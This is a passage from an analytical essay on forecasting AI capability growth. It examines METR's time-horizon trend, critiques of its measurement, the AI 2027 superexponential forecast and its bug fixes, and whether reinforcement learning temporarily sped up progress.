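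Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour horizon takes two more doublings. The horizon would reach 167 hours by mid-2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or by early 2028 at seven months. Both dates are well before the original central estimate.

It has become less clear, though, what a one-month horizon would mean. The new suite includes tasks from AI research that rely heavily on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which it can't do for these tasks. If judgment keeps lagging, an AI could reach a one-month horizon on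 checkable software tasks and still be a poor choice to run a month of research.

The commentator Ramez Naam makes a stronger complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a general capability index, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. A constant 33-fold gap would put real work about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Although four months is a short record, a lasting difference would mean that the gap keeps widening, so no fixed delay would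 correct for it.

### How even the scale is

Every slope in the table is based on the assumption that doubling task length is the same achievement at any length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which counts against that assumption, because a small gain in ability there lengthens the horizon a lot. They also split METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. Their flexible curve of difficulty predicted better than METR's straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these AIs' revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

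Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. This is expected because METR's straight-line assumption makes its horizons little more than ability scores labeled in minutes and hours. The steady climb in ability therefore looks fairly solid. The time labels are less well supported, and an extrapolation to 167 hours depends on them in a range where METR has very few human timings.

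METR treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known, although some of these times are based on a few attempts and others on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), accounts for that uncertainty throughout the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

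ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, its measured times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line. Suppose the measured time is right for one-minute tasks, but tasks measured at eight hours would take a typical professional 16 hours. The two lengths are then 9.9 doublings apart instead of 8.9, and the true doubling time is about a tenth shorter than the measured one.

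Kwa and colleagues found a bias of this type in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come with estimated human times. Horizons on that benchmark appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimates were too short for the easiest tasks, which understated the weaker models' horizons and made the trend line steeper.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR fits an exponential partly because it matched the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). The choice is harder with the Time Horizon 1.1 data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves that match the measurements about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

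Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem goes beyond METR, because no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. Without equal steps, Lewis argues, nobody can say whether capability is accelerating. This is a serious objection to inferring a rate of algorithmic progress from the slope of the trend line, but it seems too pessimistic for a forecast of the time horizon itself, which only has to predict the next readings on the same scale.

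The earlier example, with fourfold growth in compute, threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency and an elasticity of 0.48, shows why. If frontier models reach a stretch of the scale where the elasticity is twice as high, the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half, even though developers are buying chips and finding better methods as fast as before. An analyst who knows the compute figures but assumes a constant elasticity will attribute the whole change to algorithms and conclude that efficiency is now growing 36-fold a year.

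Changing the tasks can mislead in the same way. With the same elasticity and compute growth, the original suite's 165-day doubling time since 2023 implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year, while the 131-day doubling time from Time Horizon 1.1 implies about fourteenfold. Both estimates cover the same period and largely the same models.

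## The AI 2027 forecast and its superexponential curve

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI begins to automate AI research in early 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, released several supporting forecasts at the same time. One of them, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder (SC). An SC must be able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The AI does not have to be good at deciding which experiments are worth running.

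Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to reach their dates. The time-horizon-extension method extends METR's trend, but Lifland gives more weight to the other, benchmarks-and-gaps.

### From 15 minutes to ten work-years

The method starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. A work-year here is 2,000 hours.

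Lifland's figure looks far too high for an AI that only has to match good engineers because most of it is a correction for the benchmark. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured by how long the best people take. METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones, and the people METR timed were new to the code. On issues from METR's own software, newcomers like these took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular developers. Lifland therefore multiplied the six months by 20 to get the requirement on METR's scale.

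The forecasters' median estimate of the doubling time was about 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They weighed three of METR's figures: seven months for 2019–2025, three and a half months since 2024, and two and a half months on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified figure deserves little weight because Kwa and colleagues found that the benchmark's estimated task times make its trend too steep. Lengthening the time horizon from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes 16.3 doublings, which is 73 months at 4.5 months each and 114 months at seven.

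Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case it takes 10% more.

The forecasters then make two smaller adjustments, adding about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough and subtracting about 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than they have released. A simulation draws a value for each uncertain quantity, works out the date, and repeats this thousands of times.

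### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*) months

With *T* = 4.5 and *d* = 0.9, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. As *n* grows, *d*^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total time for *n* doublings approaches 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so a curve that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon in January 2029.

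The same curve can be written as a function of *t*, the number of months since the start:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.6)

After 22.5 months, halfway to infinity, the horizon is 24 hours. A plain exponential with the same starting doubling time would have reached eight hours. The curves are still only a factor of three apart, which is not much more than METR's historical measurement error, and nearly all of the divergence comes later:

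| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months | 71 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 work-years (top of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months | 365 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to an exponential forecast but only eight to a superexponential one. Lifland's correction for the benchmark, which raises the requirement from six months to ten years, adds 19 months on the exponential curve and less than five on the superexponential one. The superexponential curve therefore implies that a large gap between benchmark tasks and real work would cause little delay.

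By the time the horizon reaches ten work-years, it doubles in about 25 days, even without any speedup from AI doing research. This is a strong assumption. If effective compute doubles 3.58 times a year, as in the earlier example, the growth identity implies that the elasticity of time horizon to compute starts at 0.74 and rises to 4.1. Doubling effective compute therefore makes the horizon 1.7 times as long at first and about 18 times as long at ten work-years.

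The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on *T* and *d*. With *T* = 4.5 months, it is 30 months away if *d* is 0.85 and 90 months away if *d* is 0.95. In April 2025 the forecasters nevertheless fixed *d* at 0.9 in every superexponential simulation. The parameter is just as influential in the group's later model. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing *d* from 0.92 to 1 in that model moves the predicted date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

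### Where software progress enters

Like METR's slope, the 4.5-month doubling time combines the effects of better algorithms and more compute without separating them. Lifland and Jurkovic measure the distance to a superhuman coder in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. They account for software progress separately only when they convert those months into calendar time.

For the conversion, they assume that algorithms supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and compute supplied the other half. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half, so if it multiplies algorithmic progress by *m*, overall AI progress becomes (*m* + 1) / 2 times as fast. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would multiply algorithmic progress by 8.5, and so overall progress by 4.75. Jurkovic's guess of 5.5 gives an overall multiplier of 3.25. The algorithmic multiplier starts at roughly 1.1 and rises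 towards the guessed 8.5 or 5.5 as the simulated AIs approach the milestone.

The forecast therefore contains two kinds of acceleration. Under inherent superexponentiality, later doublings of the time horizon need less AI progress. The progress multiplier shortens the calendar time each unit of AI progress takes, because AIs help with the research. This multiplier applies to all three curves, so even the "exponential" case is superexponential in calendar time.

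The forecasters also allowed for a slowdown. Growth in training compute halves from 2029 because developers can't keep raising their spending so fast. Growth in the number of human researchers slows from about 2028, which the simulation represents by halving the human-driven rate of software progress.

The effect of that second change depends on how much AI is already helping. Lifland and Jurkovic take the geometric mean of two extremes. In one, AI multiplies the human contribution, so halving that contribution halves the total. In the other, AI's contribution is added to the human one, which falls from 1 to 0.5, so the total falls by only 0.5. Without AI help, software progress falls to 0.5 times its earlier rate. If AI has already raised progress to 8.5 times that rate, the extremes are 4.25 and 8, and progress falls only to 5.8.

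The AI Futures Project confirms in a footnote to *Beyond The Last Horizon* that diminishing returns have no effect in its simulation until compute growth slows in 2029. About 55% of Lifland's original simulations had produced a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so neither diminishing returns nor the compute slowdown affected them. The simulations also had no setting for a shortage of good research ideas in 2026.

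### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised the forecast within about a month, after feedback from Peter Johnson. The median for the time-horizon-extension method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and its 80% interval from October 2025–2039 to April 2026–2052. Lifland reported how much each change contributed:

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later |
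| Superexponential growth becomes likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about the initial software share | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | 1 month later |
| Initial software share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| New schedules for labour and compute growth | no change |

The effects add up to 21 months instead of 18, partly because each comes from a separate batch of 5,000 simulations.

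The revision's largest change is to its model of software progress. In the original version, AIs that doubled the pace of this progress kept it doubled for as long as they helped. In the revision, labour and compute combine into research effort, and each doubling of the total effort so far yields the same amount of progress, so keeping up a steady pace takes ever more research.

Suppose cumulative research effort has been doubling every two years, and AI assistance then doubles the effort added each year, on top of its usual growth. Software progress at first runs twice as fast. But the cumulative total now grows faster, so doubling it again takes more effort. Software progress falls to 1.33 times its old pace after two years and 1.14 times after four. The effect of a single boost from AI fades, so sustained acceleration requires AIs that keep getting more useful.

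Raising the software share made the forecast earlier because AI assistance then speeds up more of the total progress. With a software multiplier of 8.5, a 50% share gives 4.75 times as much overall AI progress and a 55% share gives 5.1 times. A larger share also makes the forecast more vulnerable if software progress falters.

In the revised method, growth starts out superexponential in only 25% of simulations. In the others, it may become superexponential later, with a probability that rises with the time horizon. Lifland explains this by saying that the arguments for easier doublings are stronger for long tasks.

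The superexponential curve saves much less time if doublings start getting shorter late. Suppose each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one work-month, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches ten work-years in 65 months, compared with 37 if doublings start getting shorter at a 15-minute horizon and 73 if they never do. So 28 of the 36 months that the superexponential curve saves depend on doublings getting shorter while the horizon is still below one work-month.

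### titotal's critique and the interpolation bug

In June 2025, a physicist with the forum username titotal published a long critique of the forecast. The AI Futures Project replied at the end of the year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It rejected most of the objections but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, one of which moved the forecast by nine months.

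That mistake came to light when titotal ran the simulation backwards. If AI assistance speeds up software research today, it should have helped less in earlier years and not at all before anyone used AI for research. The multiplier on software progress should therefore fall towards 1 as the simulation goes back in time. In the published code it fell below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed research.

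The code raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 by equal ratios, so halfway to the milestone it was the geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply equal ratios only to the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5 and is 0.87 at the halfway point, for a multiplier of 1.87. With software as half of progress, overall AI progress at that point is 1.43 times as fast as in 2024 under the intended formula and 2.03 times as fast under the code's. The error also explains the strange results for the past. At a point before the start by a quarter of the distance to the milestone, the code's formula gives a multiplier of 0.66 and the intended one gives 1.03.

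The group's two accounts leave it somewhat unclear which method the bug affected. *Timelines Forecast* puts the correction under benchmarks-and-gaps and says the bug changed "our model's" median by about nine months. The response attributes the nine months to the original time-horizon-extension method.

A rough calculation with median inputs supports that. The milestone of ten work-years is 77 months of progress away on the exponential curve and 41 on the superexponential one, including the four months for speed and cost. Without the slowdowns of 2028 and 2029, the code converts these to about 40 and 21 calendar months, while the intended formula gives about 50 and 27. The bug therefore brought the milestone forward by about ten months on the exponential curve and five on the superexponential one, close to the published figure.

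The May revision had not fixed the bug. With every correction included, Lifland's median for this method moves back more than two years, to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%. The underlying view of time horizons is mostly unchanged. The AI Futures Project calls revisions like this normal for such a young field, which is fair, but they are also a good reason not to put much weight on any one version's median.

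titotal also objected that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. If today's AIs had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the horizon would still become infinite after 45 months. The authors reply that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. On their view the doubling time depends on how capable AIs are, so a much lower horizon calls for a much longer first doubling. With that correction, AIs at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for their first doubling and 159 years to reach 15 minutes.

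This answers the objection as titotal put it, but a practical difficulty remains. *T* and *d* alone set the date when the curve reaches infinity, and nobody knows either value well.

Another objection concerned release dates. *Timelines Forecast* had suggested that the trend would look more superexponential after accounting for the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. titotal pointed out that this adjustment has the opposite effect. If a company finished an old model seven months before its release and a new one only one month before, the models were finished six months further apart than they were released, so progress was slower than it looked. The authors now agree that the argument was mistaken.

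The AI 2027 forecasters also concede most of the complaint about their best-known graph. The curve they published and shared online did not come from the simulation. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling was meant to be 15% easier than the last, but a separate bug applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead. When new models landed near this curve, members of the group cited them as modest support for the forecast. They say that a typical simulated path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 has lower horizons in 2025 than the published curve, so the same models would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines if compared with that path. They add that such results are mostly evidence about the doubling time and only weak evidence about whether it is shrinking.

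titotal thinks that people should not base major decisions on a model without a strong theoretical basis or a good record against data. The forecast's authors reply that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that using an explicit model plus intuition is better than using intuition alone. They agree with titotal that many different curves fit the past data, so their case for this particular family of curves depends on theory.

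### Are long tasks easier to lengthen?

One theoretical argument for a superexponential curve, which METR's researchers mention, is that an AI that can do everything expert humans can do has an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure in April 2025 whether an AI could reach an infinite time horizon. METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, without comparing them with people, and even an excellent AI might fail more often as tasks get longer. The AI Futures Project now thinks an infinite horizon is likely if the AI gets time and compute in proportion to the task's length.

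The AI 2027 forecast considers human programmers sped up 100 times, who could each make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 1.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.984^100, or 80%. The 80% horizon would then be infinite as long as the success rate of a single attempt never fell below 1.6%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise success. Both assumptions are doubtful for a ten-year project. Someone who misunderstands the problem is likely to misunderstand it on every attempt.

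*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* argues that this reasoning nearly begs the question, because if superintelligence needs superexponential growth, one could equally conclude that the current trajectory doesn't lead to superintelligence. The essay adds that a superintelligence might have a horizon of thousands or even billions of years, which is still finite.

The response suggests in a footnote that a huge finite horizon would also point towards superexponential growth, because no plausible exponential would reach it by the time other methods predict superintelligence. This argument depends on when one expects superintelligence. A horizon of a million work-years is 33 doublings from 15 minutes. Exponential growth would reach it in about 12 years if the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, and in about 19 years if it doubled every seven months. That is fast enough for someone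 who expects superintelligence in the 2040s.

Even if the horizon must become infinite one day, it could follow an exponential until shortly before then. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the original time horizon paper, accepts the argument for eventual superexponential growth but says there is little data on how superexponential it will be, and a forecast of the next few years depends on that.

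The other argument, from the group's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is that long tasks rely on general skills. A person completes a huge project by dividing it into stages, noticing mistakes, changing the plan and learning what they need on the way, not through a special ability for twenty-year tasks. An AI that masters these general skills could apply them to tasks of any length. Going from one second to one day should therefore take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

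If this is right, the elasticity of time horizon to compute does rise with the horizon. But the evidence so far comes mainly from people. Employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, which works because human performance on short and long tasks is closely related. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* notes that AIs can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do. It also warns that an AI may reach a one-week horizon on METR's suite well before it can do a real week's work, so the easier doublings might not begin until the measured horizon is several months.

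Its author still finds it plausible that time-horizon growth is inherently superexponential, especially inside AI companies, where few projects last much longer than a year. Such projects would be easier to split into week-long pieces than most other work, an argument similar to Cotra's about bundles of shorter tasks.

*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* suggests a different explanation of why long tasks are hard, which gives no reason to expect a bend. It treats a task as only as hard as its hardest part, so longer tasks tend to be harder because they have more parts and are more likely to include a very hard one. Suppose a task's difficulty is the highest of *n* random draws and an AI's ability is the highest of *k* draws from the same distribution. Each of the *n* + *k* draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the AI succeeds with probability *k* / (*k* + *n*), which is METR's S-shaped curve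 with β = 1.

On this account, doubling the time horizon always means doubling *k*, which is the same step on a logarithmic scale of ability whether the horizon is minutes or years. If ability on that scale rises steadily, the horizon grows exponentially. Hilton doubts the argument from general skills and thinks it unreasonable to give more than 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. In a reply, a writer from the forecasting side mostly agrees about the data but disagrees about the theory, finding it extremely unintuitive that later doublings would need as much effective compute as earlier ones.

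Lifland's intuition is that the bend becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. He wrote this intuition down for the response without checking what it implied for the curve. A four-month project seems to him to involve much more planning and error correction than a one-month project. His guesses about relative difficulty correspond to *d* ≈ 0.93 for hours compared with weeks, and *d* ≈ 0.7 for weeks compared with years.

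If *d* is 0.93 up to one work-month and 0.7 after that, ten work-years is 39 months away, almost the same as with a constant 0.9. If *d* is 1 up to one work-month and 0.7 after that, it is 56 months away. The mild early bend, which Lifland feels less strongly about, therefore brings that date forward by 17 months. The arguments about years-long projects give this bend little support, and the evidence for it would have to come from tasks AIs can already do.

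### What the faster trend since 2024 can show

The available evidence of that kind is the recent speedup, which *Timelines Forecast* lists first among the reasons for superexponential growth. METR's doubling time was seven months over 2019–2025 but three and a half months for 2024–2025. The same speedup had already helped bring the assumed doubling time down to 4.5 months. If it justifies neither the shorter doubling time nor the 10% shrinkage, a time horizon of ten work-years is 114 months away. If it justifies only the shorter doubling time, the wait is 73 months, and if it justifies both, the wait is 37 months.

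Using the speedup for the second purpose assumes that doublings got faster because horizons got longer. But the cause could also be something developers did in 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act as agents might be responsible, and *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes their warning that this could be a one-time boost. Better training is an algorithmic gain that would shorten doublings in 2024 whatever the horizon was, and it gives no reason to expect doublings to shrink further as tasks grow from hours to months.

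Either a higher elasticity or faster algorithmic progress would fit the growth identity, but they imply very different times for the next ten doublings. If the first doubling takes three and a half months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, all ten take 23 months. The ten doublings take 35 months if developers keep up the faster algorithmic progress, and 70 months if the boost is already over.

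Data from older models doesn't settle which curve is right either. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an 80% horizon of about one minute. Under the 10% rule, the horizon should have taken 23 months to rise from one minute to 15, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did come out 23 months after GPT-4. But a plain exponential with a six-month doubling time fits those two models equally well. In their response, the forecasters reported that after they fixed the interpolation bug, their superexponential curve matched METR's past data much better than before. They attributed this largely to luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing.

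Comparing different kinds of work would be more informative. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If the doubling time depends on the horizon according to the 10% rule, it should be 1.8 to 2 times as long for visual computer use as for software at any given date. If better training caused the speedup, and the new methods worked for both, doublings should have become faster in both areas at about the same time.

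Part of the acceleration could also be measurement error. According to METR, its researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The curve-fitting mistake described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) could also have made a straight line appear to bend upward.

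In the response, the AI Futures Project agrees that the speedup is not strong evidence for inherent superexponentiality. By then it had raised its estimate of the current doubling time back to between five and a half and six months. A single new model is weak evidence of the trend, because the implied doubling time depends on the starting date. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes implies a doubling time of seven months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but just over five months if measured from the forecast's publication five weeks later. The response gives four months for the second figure because it counts one month too few between April and August. The AI Futures Project still says it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, because of the theoretical arguments.

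Results from late 2026 fit both curves. Before adding any speedup from AI research, the April 2025 inputs give an 80% horizon in November 2026 of about five hours on the exponential curve and 11 hours on the superexponential one. METR's November update gave the best models a 50% horizon of about a work week. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best models' 80% horizon is roughly seven to ten hours. The 4.5-month doubling time has held up well, and better than METR's seven months, but the two curves still differ by only about a factor of two, which is no more than the usual error in a single measurement.

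## The view that reinforcement learning sped up the trend for a time

The faster growth since 2024 could also be a temporary boost from the expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This was once a small final stage after pretraining. Developers then scaled it up enormously, using coding and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

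*METR Time Horizons*, posted in early 2026, bases a forecast on this explanation. Its author estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, doubling every 3.5 months. The author expects growth to slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by about the end of that year, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. The median forecast puts AGI three years away, in about early 2029.

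The author first checks whether the speedup is limited to METR's tasks, and finds that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The author concludes that at least one of three things must be true: AIs can max out these benchmarks without being close to AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The author's best guess is that the fast pace is temporary.

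A slowdown would still leave AI well ahead of the old trend. Over two years, horizons that double every 3.5 months double 6.9 times instead of 3.4, so they end up about ten times longer than they would have been. At the old pace, reaching that level would take another two years.

The three-year median also seems to reflect a lot of weight on faster paths. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. If growth slows steadily through 2026 and then stays at seven months per doubling, the horizon reaches about 30 hours at the end of 2026 and 320 hours (two work-months) at the end of 2028, which is short for AGI. If the fast pace instead lasts through 2027, the author expects six-month horizons in early 2028. AI could then double the speed of research inside AI companies, and models would reach broadly human-level abilities in 2028 or 2029.

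### How a small stage can outgrow the budget

Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. The developer can increase that stage 16-fold a year for a while by giving it a larger share:

| Year | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Growth of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| 1 | 400 | 16 | 4% | 16× |
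| 2 | 1,600 | 256 | 16% | 16× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 64% | 16× |
| 4 | 25,600 | 16,384 | 64% | 4× |

Another 16-fold increase in year 4 would need 65,536 units, more than twice the whole budget. From then on, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

Suppose each doubling of reinforcement learning's share of training compute adds half a doubling to the time horizon, on top of the old trend. If the share doubles twice a year for three years, the horizon doubles one extra time each year, and its doubling time falls from seven months to 4.4. In year 4, the doubling time returns to seven months, but the horizon remains eight times longer than it would have been, a lead of 21 months. This calculation slightly overstates the boost because reinforcement learning takes some compute from pretraining, so pretraining compute grows only 1.7-fold in year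 3.

The boost depends on reinforcement learning's initial share of training compute. Growing from 1% to 100% allows 6.6 doublings, but growing from 10% allows only 3.3. When forecasters discussed how to extrapolate METR's trend in August 2025, one argument was that reinforcement learning had nearly caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. On that view, the boost would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year rather than by two years.

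The same argument included a later slowdown in total compute. A five-gigawatt data-centre campus would cost about $200 billion, so developers might not build one on schedule. The horizons that the old trend implied for 2030 would then arrive between 2030 and 2032, with models completing month-long tasks half the time but not yet 80% of the time. By contrast, extending the trends gave a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 at the recent pace and by the end of 2029 at the long-run pace, so even the date of this fairly near milestone depended by about two years on whether the boost lasted.

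### Compute growth or algorithmic progress?

Total training compute grows fourfold every year in the example, so in the growth identity, compute growth cannot explain the speedup. The extra progress counts as algorithmic progress because the developer gets a longer time horizon from the same total compute. But researchers need not have invented anything new after year 0, because they already had a method that worked and put more compute into it.

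An analyst who counted reinforcement learning compute separately would see that input grow 16-fold a year and attribute the same gains to compute growth. Calling them algorithmic progress is also reasonable, but the resulting rate is a misleading measure of how fast researchers find better methods. With the earlier example's figures, a 3.5-month doubling time implies algorithmic progress of 36-fold a year. That estimate falls back to threefold when reinforcement learning's share of compute stops rising, even if researchers keep finding better methods at the same pace.

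Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speedup to progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning, rather than to developers putting in more research effort. A model that derives algorithmic progress from research effort would leave out such a gain unless it also allowed the returns to effort to change.

A third possibility is that the elasticity of time horizon to compute has risen. *METR Time Horizons* notes that effective compute also grows roughly tenfold a year. If that rate has been steady, the elasticity was about 0.5 before 2024 and has been about 1 since. The author suspects that the matching growth rates are a coincidence and that something else, such as models using more compute while they work, is temporarily lengthening horizons.

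Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, attributes the general speedup in AI progress mainly to long chains of reasoning, which models learn through reinforcement learning and then use when answering. The extra compute used for answering isn't part of training compute. Some newer models keep improving when they get more compute per task than they used in training. Tillman expects developers to get better at using this extra compute, for example by coordinating several AIs. If so, gains from reinforcement learning could continue after its share of training compute levels off.

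### How good is the evidence for the cause?

The clearest comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Better pretraining can hardly explain a difference that large, and the paper attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

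Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the timing more systematically. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and the line for reasoning models doesn't specify when the faster improvement would stop. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning, reasoning and compute use per task all grew within the same few months, so their effects cannot be separated using these data.

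The fourth measure, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, shows no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The lack of acceleration is what one would expect if practice on particular kinds of task caused the speedup, although there is only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

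Measuring the trend from 2024 also makes the speedup look larger, because it starts near the end of a slow period. GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had reached only about nine minutes by May 2024. From GPT-4 to o3, which reached 110 minutes in April 2025, the average doubling time was 5.6 months. Part of the apparent speedup may therefore be a recovery from the slowdown. The slowdown is also evidence against explaining the speedup by the time-horizon scale alone, because it happened within the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found horizons easiest to lengthen.

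Whether the boost appeared to have ended by early 2026 depended on the success rate used to measure time horizons. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the post-2024 trend at 50% success but on it, or slightly below, at 80%. Its 80% horizon was about one hour, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, which is one doubling every six months and close to the old pace. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* likewise sees stagnation after GPT-4 in the 80% chart, then a rapid rise up to o3, then a return to the earlier slope.

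METR's suite has many more one-hour tasks than twelve-hour ones, which is a reason to trust the 80% figures more. But those figures depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. If an alternative curve doubled Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to two hours, which is possible given METR's tests, and left the earlier figure unchanged, the doubling time would be four months and the slowdown would disappear.

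### Greenblatt's update in August 2025

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already considered a temporary boost in a post written after GPT-5's release. He wrote that he had thought a large scale-up of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Horizons had grown faster than their historical rate that year, but the data also fitted a one-time jump at o3 followed by roughly normal growth.

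Greenblatt therefore forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would give a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. At the same rate, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in about four years. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and his probability that it would do so by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

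His argument for a possible slowdown, unlike the budget argument, is that reinforcement learning might have diminishing returns when developers keep applying it to the same pretrained model. GPT-5's pretrained model was probably not much better than those of its predecessors. If so, better pretraining could restart the gains even with reinforcement learning's share unchanged. The unusually fast fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 may have restarted them.

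### Training data as the main driver

Another explanation covers the whole trend, not just the recent speedup. Like Hilton's, it treats long tasks as hard because they have more parts, or subtasks. The philosopher Toby Ord has shown that a constant chance of failure on each one fits METR's results reasonably well. If an AI fails each subtask with probability *P*, its chance of completing *n* of them is

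success probability = (1 − *P*)^*n*

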